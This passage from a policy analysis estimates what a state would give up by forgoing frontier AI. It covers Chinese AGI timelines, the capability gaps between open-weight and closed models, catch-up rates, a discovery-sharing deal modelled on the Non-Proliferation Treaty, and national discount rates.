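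### What Beijing believes

China's timeline matters more than any other recipient's, and specialists disagree about it. They disagree partly over how to translate *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or merely general-purpose AI that handles many tasks without matching people at every one.

In its 15th Five-Year Plan, adopted in March 2026, China promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, and interprets "explore" as a hedge. Qian argues in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that "general artificial intelligence" must now mean AGI, because the plan treats general-purpose large models as a separate track.

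Not everyone accepts that reading. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes an essay by the Chinese scholar Lu Chuanying, who says that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. The collection was published in June, three months after the plan, but Lu may have written the essay before the plan came out, or may take the term to mean general-purpose AI. The forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* notes that AGI gets less than half a sentence in a 140-page document.

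*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) makes the fullest case that Beijing is serious about AGI. Johnson traces the goal from a 2017 national plan through a state-backed AGI institute founded in Beijing in 2020 to the "AI+" plan of August 2025, which has milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, to seize the advantage in AI. Johnson argues that spreading AI through the economy and developing more advanced AI are parts of one strategy, so Beijing's talk of using AI in factories and hospitals doesn't mean it is indifferent to AGI.

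More recent evidence points the same way. Thompson reports on a leaked transcript from May 2026 in which the founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, sounds devoted to building AGI. In November the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) cites Sheehan's view that this is the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. However, the article does not call for slowing down, and it may reflect only the journal's own view, not a change in policy.

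Sceptics look mainly at money and chips. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, staged a debate in early 2025 and sided with the sceptic. After the Politburo first used the disputed term in 2023, the Party's newspaper explained it as AI that can do several tasks. The industry ministry then funded "AGI" projects with data centres of just 1,024 chips, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. China added an estimated one million or more AI chips in 2024, but spread them over many small sites. A government expecting AGI within a few years would probably have concentrated them.

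Other observers see different priorities. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials focused on domestic uses of AI that they can monitor and steer. Sheehan told Thompson that China's leaders care about AI far more than any other technology, but that they don't share the American tendency to judge each new development by whether it brings AGI closer.

Much of this evidence is compatible, because a government can want AGI badly without expecting it soon. Johnson shows that Beijing wants AGI, while ChinaTalk examines whether Beijing expects it within years. In July 2026, Xi warned of a "new historical injustice" in AI. Analysts in CNA's *Xi Jinping warns of ‘new historical injustice’ in AI* (2026) say the warning draws on an old fear of falling behind in technological revolutions, which Beijing could have without expecting AGI by any particular date.

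Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", which seems about right for the leadership. Many Chinese researchers think AGI will need robots that learn from the physical world, which implies a slower route than the automated coding that American laboratories rely on. But Qian warns against judging by words alone. MiniMax, a Chinese company with a purely commercial reputation, said in February that AI was generating 80 percent of its new code, but made no announcement about AGI. Chinese laboratories could thus be closer to automating AI research than the Chinese leadership's language suggests, and the leadership might abruptly shorten its timeline once it noticed.

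None of these sources states when Xi or the Politburo expects AGI. The evidence supports a late estimate of their expected date, with a very wide range and more weight on early dates than an analyst would have given in early 2025.

### From evidence to a probability distribution

An analyst should first choose the milestone at which the prize would be won, because an automated coder and a fully automated economy may arrive decades apart. The analyst should then write down a few complete forecasts that officials could plausibly hold. In this illustration, the near view follows the AI Futures Project's November forecast, the middle view uses the American practitioners' median of 2032, and the late view uses the expert panel's forecast, including its 20 percent chance of no AGI before 2100. Most of the other figures are invented.

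The analyst then estimates how likely each piece of evidence would be if officials held each view. Suppose a government has no large national computing programme. The analyst puts the chance of this at 10 percent if its leaders hold the near view, 40 percent if they hold the middle view and 80 percent if they hold the late view. Suppose its senior officials have also warned in public about self-improving AI. The analyst puts the chance of this at 60, 50 and 20 percent under the same three views.

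Multiplying the two chances gives 0.06 for the near view, 0.20 for the middle and 0.16 for the late. If the three views seemed equally plausible beforehand, dividing each product by their sum, 0.42, gives weights of 14, 48 and 38 percent. The last column of the table combines the views using these weights.

| AGI by the end of | Near view | Middle view | Late view | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
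| 2027 | 50% | 10% | 1% | 12% |
| 2030 | 80% | 35% | 5% | 30% |
| 2035 | 90% | 70% | 12% | 51% |
| 2050 | 97% | 90% | 40% | 72% |
| 2065 | 98% | 93% | 60% | 81% |
| 2100 | 99% | 95% | 80% | 90% |

The combined median date for AGI is about 2035. The middle half of the distribution runs from roughly 2029 to 2055, with a 10 percent chance that AGI comes after 2100 or never.

A narrower range would be hard to defend, though this one may look too wide to be useful. In August, Lifland, who studies the subject full time, gave a 10 percent chance that an automated coder would arrive before June 2027 and a 10 percent chance that it would arrive after October 2070. An outsider estimating a government's beliefs about AGI has to allow for the officials' own uncertainty and for the chance of having misread them. If the middle half of the estimate (the 25th to 75th percentile) spans less than about fifteen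 years, a payer should be suspicious of it, unless the government has stated its forecast privately and in detail.

A single piece of evidence can also change the result considerably. Without the officials' warnings about self-improving AI, the weights become 8, 31 and 62 percent and the median moves from 2035 to about 2044. The analyst should therefore ask colleagues to assign the chances independently. Related evidence should be counted once, because ten ministries repeating a sentence from a national plan provide little more information than the plan itself. Interest rates can provide another check, although they reflect investors' beliefs, which officials may not share.

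A payer should keep the separate views as well as the combined column, because the government may firmly hold one of them and could then demand more than an offer based on the average. If its ministries disagree, the weights should favour those with a say in the negotiation. A head of government who listens to the security services may act on a much earlier date than the one in the national plan.

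## Judging whether a latecomer can still catch up

The price of restraint depends partly on whether the state could have reached the frontier. The catch-up window is the time a trailing state has to reach the frontier before the leader's advantage becomes permanent. It closes when AGI arrives, or sooner if the leader gains a lead that can't be closed. An analyst has to judge how long the window will stay open and how likely the state is to reach the frontier in that time. The catch-up rate (k) in the price formula represents that likelihood.

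### How far behind the followers are

The usual way to measure a gap is to find when a leading model first scored as well as the follower's best model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this on 3 December for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

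Most other measurements give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared Chinese with American models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measured the gap by the length of tasks models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* looked only at hacking skills, and *How far behind are open models?* separated tests with public questions from tests with private ones.

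| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best public closed models, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
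| Mozilla | Open-weight and closed models, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Open-weight and closed models, hacking skills | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight and closed models, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight and closed models, private tests | 8 to 10 months |

Public tests seem to make followers look closer to the leaders than they are, perhaps because developers can prepare for questions they have seen. At the end of October, the testing company Artificial Analysis added software engineering, scientific research and more unpublished questions to its main index. 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth in the world on the old version and twelfth on the new one, where it scores 47 against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2.

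By contrast, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the gap between the top American and Chinese models has almost completely closed. Business Today (2026) gives the underlying figure, an American lead of 2.7 percent in March. But Stanford HAI also warns that models are becoming too capable for the tests, and a test on which every leading model scores near the maximum can't show a large lead.

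The gap also depends on the skill. Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous model, was 95 days behind at launch by Raschka's measure. Yet *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that in July it scored 32.2 percent in a British and American government assessment of hacking ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. An analyst should therefore measure the gap in the abilities that make up most of the prize. A general index may mislead a government that wants frontier AI mainly for its armed forces.

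All these figures compare models that the public can use. Leading laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the true gaps are probably somewhat longer.

### What a latecomer needs

Computing power is the most obvious shortage. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. New capacity grows about 2.5 times a year, so a country with a seventh of the American total has roughly what the United States had two years ago. Chinese models are much less than two years behind, which means China makes up most of the shortfall in other ways.

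One of these is renting advanced foreign chips through partners abroad, which is still how Chinese laboratories largely train their frontier models. The American restrictions of November 2026 target this route. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) says that practitioners at an AI conference in Shanghai put Huawei's AI chips about two generations behind the leading foreign ones. It also says that Chinese contacts thought usable domestic machines for printing the most advanced chips were about five years away. If they are right, a chip shortage could hold China back badly if AGI comes in two years, but much less if it comes in ten.

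A country with money and cheap energy may find it easier to attract data centres than to build a frontier programme. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some American laboratories would like to build abroad for the energy and the capital. But the host of a foreign company's data centre does not control the chips, and it may have few people who know how to train a frontier model. Experienced teams are hard to hire quickly. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, argues that China has dozens of strong laboratories, compared with three champions in the United States. China could continue if it lost one of them, but a middle power with a single national laboratory could not.

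Methods spread more easily than chips or people. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides China's capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States. The second part includes smuggled chips, espionage and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The paper singles out distillation because it probably matters a lot and is relatively fixable. A leader that blocks it lowers the follower's k, so the follower gives up less by exercising restraint. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) shows that prominent American developers also borrow from China, building products on Chinese open models.

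Open-weight models give every country a starting point a few months behind the frontier. But downloading a model is much easier than building the next one, so not every country becomes a competitor. Open-weight models may have a larger effect by shrinking the prize (V). The supply could end, however. Graylin and colleagues cite July press reports that Beijing was considering limits on exporting its most advanced models.

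### When a few months matter

Suppose a follower is three months behind and both countries progress at the same steady speed. The gap stays at three months, and few customers or generals would notice it. Now suppose AI begins to do much of the leader's research and doubles the leader's speed, while the follower's speed stays the same. METR estimated roughly that speedup for Anthropic in November. After a year the leader has made two years of ordinary progress and the follower has made one, so the gap has grown from three months to fifteen.

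The follower may get the same doubling of research speed three months later, once its own AI is good enough. The gap then stays at three months, but each month contains twice as much progress. If AI eventually made research ten times as fast, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of ordinary progress, perhaps enough to settle a military contest before the follower reached the same capabilities.

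*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) defines a race as more decisive when a small lead in performance produces a larger chance of victory. The researchers find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Whether the AI race is decisive depends largely on whether progress accelerates. If progress runs into limits for a while, a state a few months behind can use the same tools in its factories and ministries almost as soon as the leader does.

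祁, who runs an AI business, suspects that AI-driven research has already begun to widen the American lead. The evidence is thin. Artificial Analysis changed its index at about the time the gap appeared, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the frontier when its weights came out, closer than Kimi K3 had been.

Growth trends are also hard to interpret. Mozilla estimates that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. But in April the AI Futures Project put the doubling time for leading models at about four months, and at that rate open-weight models would take more than ten years to catch up.

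### Does the first to AGI stay ahead?

Some analysts expect that the first state to reach AGI will keep its lead for good, because its AI would improve itself faster than any follower could learn. The leader might also use its head start to stop others from reaching AGI. Commercial advantages could add to the lead. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, and that revenue pays for further investment. An earlier Interconnects post describes open models as perpetually catching up, because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

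Others expect followers to copy cheaply, and their predictions have been more accurate so far. According to SemiAnalysis, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o's release. By September 2026, Mozilla found that the best open model scored three points below the leading closed model and cost 60 percent as much.

This record comes from models that leaders sold to the public, and public access made them easy to study and distil. A laboratory that kept its best model for internal research would give followers much less to copy. The success of copying up to 2026 is therefore weak evidence about whether latecomers could catch up after AI takes over AI research.

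The dispute affects the size of the prize, V, as well as k. If copying is easy, a latecomer is more likely to reach the frontier but gains less from being there. If the first state keeps its lead, the prize is enormous but a latecomer is less likely to win it. It would therefore be a mistake to combine the high k of the first view with the large V of the second, though a government that wants a high payment might well do so.

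Foreign policy experts are also split on how widely frontier AI capability will be spread in 2035. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports a Council on Foreign Relations survey in which 46 percent expected it to be concentrated and 54 percent expected it to be widespread. The 362 respondents answered on a scale from two or three capable actors to dozens, and only 10 percent chose a score near the middle. An average of their answers would describe a future that few of them expect, so an analyst should calculate the price of restraint separately for the concentrated and widespread outcomes.

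Age accounts for part of the split. Sixty-one percent of respondents aged 35 to 49 expected concentration, compared with 32 percent of those aged 65 or over. The older group made up about two-fifths of those who gave their age, so a younger sample would probably have leaned towards concentration. The survey is also mostly North American (84 percent), and only 39 percent of respondents rated themselves as familiar with the technical side of AI.

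The answers also suggest which events should make an analyst revise k. More than 65 percent said a major open-source frontier release would spread capability. More than 60 percent said nationalising a frontier laboratory, or a serious accident, would concentrate it.

### Choosing a catch-up rate for three kinds of state

Few people have an intuition about k, but many could say how likely a state is to reach the frontier within some number of years. If that chance is p and the number of years is N, then:

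k = −ln(1 − p) / N

For example, a 50 percent chance within five years gives a k of about 0.14. The estimate should assume that the leader keeps going, as it would without a deal.

For a close follower such as China, the record since 2023 puts a rough upper limit on k. By Epoch AI's index, every frontier model from 2023 to 2025 was American. With a k of 1, China would have had only a 5 percent chance of going three years without success. With a k of 0.25, the chance would have been 47 percent. Stanford HAI's finding that DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025 is a reason not to set k much lower, although a match lasting weeks is not the lasting success that the formula assumes. A k of 0.25 seems reasonable.

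The survey gives a starting point for estimating k for a rich middle power. In it, 54 percent of experts expected that dozens of actors would be able to build frontier AI in 2035. If we treat that share as a probability, and assume the state has an even chance of being among those actors and no chance otherwise, its overall chance is 27 percent over nine years, and k is about 0.035. The even chance is a guess, and the share of experts who expect an outcome is not really its probability.

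A state with little computing power would probably miss out even if dozens of actors succeeded, since some of them would be companies. A 4 to 5 percent chance of success by 2035 gives a k of about 0.005.

The table shows the chance of catching up and, in brackets, the price of restraint for a prize of 100 and a discount rate of 3 percent. The prices are illustrative and, as before, leave out saved costs and avoided danger.

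| State | AGI in 2 years | AGI in 10 years | AGI in 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close follower (k = 0.25) | 39% (37) | 92% (68) | 99.8% (47) |
| Rich middle power (k = 0.035) | 7% (6) | 30% (22) | 58% (28) |
| Little computing power (k = 0.005) | 1% (1) | 5% (4) | 12% (6) |

If AGI is two years away, a latecomer's chance of catching up depends almost entirely on whether it already has chips and experienced teams, so the close follower is the only one of the three whose restraint is worth much. Over ten years, a middle power could build data centres and train people, which makes its restraint worth buying. Over twenty-five years, it could change so much that its k is little more than a guess. The middle power's price is higher with AGI twenty-five years away than with AGI ten years away, because the price peaks at about 22 years.

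An error in k distorts the close follower's price most when AGI is near. If its k could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7, its price ranges from 17 to 71 when AGI is two years away, but only from 43 to 47 when AGI is twenty-five years away. A payer that expects AGI soon should therefore focus on measuring the follower's chips and laboratories, and can be less careful about its discount rate.

A latecomer may also lose the chance to catch up before AGI arrives. If automated research made the leader impossible to catch after one year, the close follower's price with AGI in two years would fall from 37 to 21. The same assumption makes little sense for the last column, because research that fast would probably bring AGI well before twenty-five years.

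### Sharing discoveries with a laggard

A leader can also offer technology in exchange for restraint. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager model two states that accumulate AI discoveries over many rounds. Research costs money and sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states. Each discovery brings some ordinary benefit, and one of them will be transformative AI, but nobody knows which. The first state to reach it gains in every later round, and the other state loses.

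Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final discovery to itself. If either state breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

The leader loses less by sharing its older discoveries than it seems to. A racing laggard would have made those discoveries by itself at the same average pace, so the leader gives up an advantage it would have lost anyway. The laggard saves the cost of research, and both states suffer fewer accidents.

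Whether sharing keeps the laggard out depends on how much ordinary discoveries are worth. If they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind stays out, and the leader may not have to share anything. If they are worth a lot, no deal holds, however far behind the laggard is. If their value is in between and the stakes of transformative AI are high, a deal holds only if the laggard is a moderate distance behind, which in one example is exactly two discoveries. In that example, a laggard one discovery behind would rather race, and a leader three ahead would rather stop sharing. But if accidents are harmful enough, the leader still gains by sharing to keep even a distant laggard out of research.

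Cash often works less well in this model. A laggard that takes cash falls further behind with every discovery, so the leader has less and less reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee the payments stopping and would restart its programme before then. The leader foresees that too and would stop paying even earlier. Each side keeps moving earlier in response to the other until no deal is possible. Cash can still work if discoveries are rare, because the payments then last a long time. A single payment at the start fails because the laggard can take the money and keep racing.

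Stafford and Trager's real-world example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States without nuclear weapons objected to the first American and Soviet draft, and the superpowers then added guarantees of access to civilian nuclear technology. According to a 1958 American estimate, several of the objectors could have built a bomb within a decade. Today about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and nine have them. The example gives only mixed support for sharing. Some studies that Stafford and Trager cite found that states receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons, although one of these also found that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely.

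The model implies that the price of AI restraint depends on the form of payment. A state that abstains for cash loses its ability to catch up, so it should ask for more and want a larger share of it early. A state that receives discoveries keeps the option of racing again, so it can accept less. The value of the discoveries also counts towards the price. If the close follower in the table asks for 37 and values the shared technology at 25, the leader has to provide only another 12. Rented access to the leader's models, which Forethought proposes, is probably more like cash, because the recipient learns little from it about building its own.

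To get this stability, the leader has to accept a capable rival. It also has to judge whether the gap between them is one at which sharing works. The model measures that gap in discoveries, and nobody has converted discoveries into months, so a gap of 93 days could be too small or too large for a deal. The answer is clearer for the state with little computing power. Its threat to race is hardly credible, so a leader would have little reason to share anything in return for its restraint.

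## Estimating a national discount rate

No government publishes the discount rate it would use when deciding whether to give up frontier AI. Analysts can start instead from the official rate that many finance ministries set for judging public projects, such as roads and hospitals, or from the government's bond yield, which is what it pays to borrow. The official rate is mostly a judgement about how a society should weigh its future, while the bond yield depends on what investors want in return for waiting.

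All the rates below are real, meaning they apply to inflation-adjusted sums. If an offer consists of fixed dollar payments, the analyst has to adjust them for expected inflation before discounting.

### The Ramsey rule

Britain and several other countries base their official rate on the Ramsey rule, named after the economist Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + μg

The first term, δ, is pure time preference, the rate at which a society discounts benefits simply because they come later. The second term accounts for people getting richer. Consumption per person is expected to grow at a yearly rate g, and μ measures how quickly extra income loses value as income rises. If μ is 1, an extra pound is worth half as much to someone with twice the income, and if μ is 1.25, it is worth about 42% as much (1/2^1.25 ≈ 0.42).

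A high rate is therefore not always a sign of short-sightedness. Take two hypothetical countries that both have a δ of 0.5 percent and a μ of 1.25. If consumption per person grows at 1.5 percent a year in one and 5 percent in the other, their rates are about 2.4 and 6.8 percent. The second country discounts more because its citizens will be much richer when the gain arrives. (If the prize would grow along with its economy, much of this difference disappears.)

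The rule alone does not easily produce a very high rate. With the same δ and μ, a rate of 10 percent requires growth of 7.6 percent a year. A rich country that behaves as if it discounted at 10 percent probably does so for some other reason, such as a shortage of cash or leaders who do not expect to be in office when the gain arrives.

### Britain's move from 3.5 to 3 percent

Britain is a useful case because its finance ministry, HM Treasury, publishes every part of its calculation and has just changed it. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) gives the old rate as 3.5 percent for the first 30 years. That rate combined 0.5 percent for pure time preference, 2 percent for growth (with μ at 1) and 1 percent for catastrophic risk, written L. L covered disruptions unrelated to the project, such as natural disasters, and included a small premium because the benefits of public projects tend to rise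 and fall with national income.

In December 2025 the Treasury appointed two economists, Freeman and Groom, to review the discount rate in the Green Book, its manual for judging public spending. Their *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026) recommended 3 percent for standard projects and 1.5 percent for those that insure society against disaster. The table compares the old rate with the recommended standard rate.

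| Part of the rate | Old value | Recommended value |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Loss of value of extra income (μ) | 1 | 1.25 |
| Growth in consumption per person (g) | 2% | 1.5% |
| Rare disasters | None | −0.5% |
| Total before L | 2.5% | 1.875%, set at 2% |
| L | 1% | 1% |
| **Official rate** | **3.5%** | **3%** |

Freeman and Groom considered the old growth figure, the British average from 1949 to 1999, out of date. They do not treat the Ramsey rule as exact, so they compared its result of 1.875 percent with bond yields, a survey and other countries' guidance before choosing 2 percent.

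L is still 1 percent, but it is now purely a premium for systematic risk, the tendency of a project's benefits to be large when the country is doing well and small when it is doing badly. Such benefits are worth less than steady benefits with the same average, because they come mostly when people need them least.

The risk of a disaster can raise or lower the discount rate, depending on what the disaster would do. If it would wipe out the benefit or the people who would have enjoyed it, there is less reason to wait, so the rate goes up. The rate goes down if the disaster would leave survivors much poorer, because there is more reason to save for them. Forecasts of harm from AI include both kinds of disaster.

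The Treasury has adopted the 3 percent rate. It announced the cut on 4 September, according to Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026), and the chancellor, John Healey, confirmed it in the Budget on 28 October. The University of York (2026), where Freeman works, reports that ministers accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and promised to review the rate every five years. For now, an analyst should treat the 1.5 percent rate as expert advice, not settled British policy.

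The recommended rates also fall over time. For standard projects, the rate drops to 2.5 percent from year 31 and to 2.25 percent from year 76, because growth may turn out to be persistently lower than expected. This decline hardly affects the price of restraint. A prize of 100 received in forty years is worth 32 today with the decline and 31 without it.

Even in Britain, the official rate would not decide the matter. Departments have to follow HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), last updated on 28 October 2026, when they propose significant spending, but it leaves objectives and policy decisions to ministers. Freeman and Groom also advise against relying on any standard rate for transformational projects, which may change the growth rate of the whole economy. A national AGI programme would surely be one. They want a detailed analysis of how such a project affects people's welfare, but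 say the same principles should apply if the Treasury does use a rate. The official rates are a reasonable starting point for pricing restraint.

### Separate rates for the prize and the danger

The prize (V) and the danger avoided (D) should probably have different discount rates.

Freeman and Groom define social insurance projects as those that reduce severe risks to society and pay off most when the economy is in steep decline. Their examples include preparing for pandemics and preventing the largest terrorist attacks. IFoA's *Shaping the future under uncertainty* (2026), a response from Britain's professional body for actuaries, adds flood defences and resilient infrastructure. Restraint that prevents an AI catastrophe is similar. It may cost a little every year with no visible benefit, yet be worth a great deal if a catastrophe would otherwise have happened. The 1.5 percent rate therefore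 suits D.

The argument for the lower rate depends on survivors being poor and valuing help highly, so it is weaker for extinction, which leaves no survivors. Preventing extinction benefits a society that carries on as normal, so a rate nearer the risk-free 2 percent seems more appropriate.

The commercial part of the prize is more like a standard project, or riskier. A national AI programme would earn most if AI worked well, in which case the country would be getting richer anyway, even if only by using foreign systems. Freeman and Groom estimate that the benefits of the average public project move 0.4 to 0.5 percent for each 1 percent change in the economy. If that exposure justifies a risk premium of 1 percent, a programme whose returns moved one for one with the economy would need a premium of about 2.2 percent, bringing the total discount rate to 4.2 percent.

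The military part is harder to classify. A defence ministry could argue that frontier AI would be most valuable in a war, and Freeman and Groom count investments that protect society in wartime as social insurance. The choice matters because a military advantage worth 100 in fifteen years is worth 64 today at 3 percent and 80 at 1.5 percent. A government that wants a higher payment therefore has a reason to present its programme as defensive, and in some cases that description would be accurate.

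Separate discount rates matter more when AGI is further away. The table uses the close follower from the catch-up estimates (k = 0.25), a prize of 100 and an invented value of 40 for the danger avoided on the date AGI arrives. It leaves out saved costs.

| AGI arrives in | Prize and danger both at 3% | Prize at 3%, danger at 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 38 | 34 |
| 30 years | 24 | 15 |

### Reading a rate from government bonds

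An ordinary bond pays a fixed sum of money, so its yield includes compensation for expected inflation. An inflation-linked bond raises its payments with prices, and its yield is therefore a real rate that anyone can look up. Freeman and Groom give these British yields for June 2026:

| Years to maturity | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real yield | 1.7% | 2.1% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.0% |

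These are close to their risk-free rate of 2 percent, which gives some confidence in both methods. But for years British real yields were far below the official rate, which Freeman and Groom attribute to special factors, including the central bank's large purchases of bonds. An analyst who inferred Britain's patience from bond yields in those years would have overestimated it.

Yields also move for reasons unrelated to patience. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) notes that since the conflict in the Middle East began, borrowing costs in all the G7 countries have risen to or near their highest levels in decades. This rise is unlikely to mean that all seven governments became less patient at the same time.

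A bond yield also leaves out the risk of the project itself, so the analyst has to add a premium. Freeman and Groom find that a calculation based on social welfare gives a premium of about 0.5 percent for the average project, while one based on financial markets gives 1.9 percent. They recommend 1 percent as a compromise between these figures and other evidence.

### Official rates in other countries

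Governments set their official discount rates at different times and for different purposes. The table gives the year or origin of each rate, because any of them may have been revised since.

| State | Official real rate | Origin | Inflation-linked bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3% | Treasury decision, 2026 | Yes |
| United States | 3% and 7% | Guidance on regulation from 2003, reinstated in 2025 | Yes |
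| France | 3.2% | Guidance on public investment, 2021 | Yes |
| Germany | 1.7% | Federal transport plan, 2016 | Yes, but no new ones since 2024 |
| Japan | 4% | Guidelines for public works, 2004 | Yes |
| China | 8% | Guidance on construction projects, 2006 | No |
| India | 12% | Asian Development Bank survey, 2007 | Very few |

These countries set their rates on different bases, so the rates don't show which country is more patient. The French rate combines a risk-free rate of 1.2 percent with a risk premium of 2 percent, and without the premium it is lower than the German rate. Under the American guidance, officials are supposed to calculate with both rates, the lower approximating what savers earn and the higher approximating the return on private investment that public spending might displace. Neither is meant to measure how much the American government cares about the future.

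China's 8 percent rate dates from a time when its economy was growing by more than 10 percent a year. The Ramsey rule gives a rough update. If consumption per person now grows by 4 percent a year, the other British values give a risk-free rate of 0.5 + 1.25 × 4 − 0.5, or 5 percent, and a total of 6 percent with the premium for risk. With growth of 3 percent, the total is 4.75 percent. An analyst who used 8 percent would greatly undervalue a distant prize. A prize of 100 in fifteen years is worth 30 today at 8 percent, 41 at 6 percent, and 49 at 4.75 percent.

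British values for δ and μ may not suit China either. HM Treasury warns that its rate may be wrong for aid projects, because growth and the risk of catastrophe differ between countries. In countries without inflation-linked bonds, the analyst can subtract expected inflation from the yield on an ordinary bond. But where the state controls much of the banking system, that yield may reflect government policy more than anyone's preference.

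### When lenders fear default

Some governments pay far more than 2 percent above inflation to borrow. Most of the extra is usually a default premium, which compensates lenders for the chance that they won't be repaid.

Suppose a government promises to repay 100 in one year, and lenders see a 6 percent chance that it will repay nothing. On average they expect 94. If a safe loan earns 2 percent, they will pay 94 ÷ 1.02, or about 92, for the promise, so the government borrows at a yield of 8.5 percent. The additional 6.5 points come from the lenders' doubts about repayment, and the country's citizens and ministers may be just as patient as those of a country that borrows at 2 percent.

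Using 8.5 percent in the price formula would therefore treat lenders' distrust of the government as the government's own preference. The premium still matters, because such a government is probably short of money and an immediate payment would spare it from borrowing at 8.5 percent. To this government, 100 today is worth as much as 15.2 a year for ten years. For a payer that borrows at 2 percent, those ten instalments would cost 137 in present value. Both sides could gain from a payment at the start, although a state that already has its money has less reason to keep its promise.

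A cash shortage can also reduce what the government would ask for the prize, since a distant gain doesn't help it pay this year's salaries. But few shortages last as long as an AGI timeline. If the analyst expects the shortage to end in three years, the rate could be 8.5 percent for those years and 3 percent afterwards. A prize of 100 in ten years is then worth 63 today, compared with 43 if the government discounted at 8.5 percent throughout and 74 if it had no shortage.

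### How AI expectations get into interest rates

A more awkward problem is that bond yields may already reflect when investors expect AGI, whereas the price formula treats the AGI timeline and the discount rate as separate.

This follows from the argument by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish that expecting either great wealth or extinction from AI pushes up real interest rates. The wealth effect works through the growth term in the Ramsey rule. For the extinction effect, a 1 percent annual chance of extinction should raise real interest rates by about one percentage point.

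Growth could have a very large effect on interest rates. Suppose investors are certain that AGI will arrive in ten years and that growth in consumption per person will then jump from 1.5 to 10 percent a year. With μ at 1.25, the real interest rate rises by 1.25 × 8.5, or about 10.6 percentage points, on that date. If the rate is 2 percent until then, a ten-year bond still yields 2 percent. A thirty-year bond covers ten years at 2 percent and twenty at 12.6 percent, so it yields about 9.1 percent.

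Uncertainty about AGI weakens this signal considerably. A promise of 100 in thirty years is worth 55 today if there is no AGI and 7 if there is. With a 50 percent chance of each, investors would pay 31, for a yield of 3.9 percent. With a 10 percent chance of AGI, they would pay 50, for a yield of 2.3 percent. The British thirty-year yield of 2.2 percent is therefore hard to reconcile with investors expecting an even chance of an AGI boom within ten years, but it barely distinguishes a chance of zero from one of 10 percent.

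The evidence on whether markets work this way is mixed. Chow and colleagues compared countries, using inflation-linked bonds and surveys of expected inflation, and found that higher growth expectations raise long-term real rates. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied American bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields moved substantially, but on average they fell and stayed lower for weeks.

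These findings are compatible. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the releases led investors to expect less growth, or to see a smaller chance of extreme outcomes such as extinction or an economy without scarcity. Lower growth expectations would suggest that restraint gives up less, while a smaller chance of extinction would mean that it avoids less danger. A fall in yields can't show which explanation is right, and two years of releases is a small sample in a market that reacts to all kinds of news.

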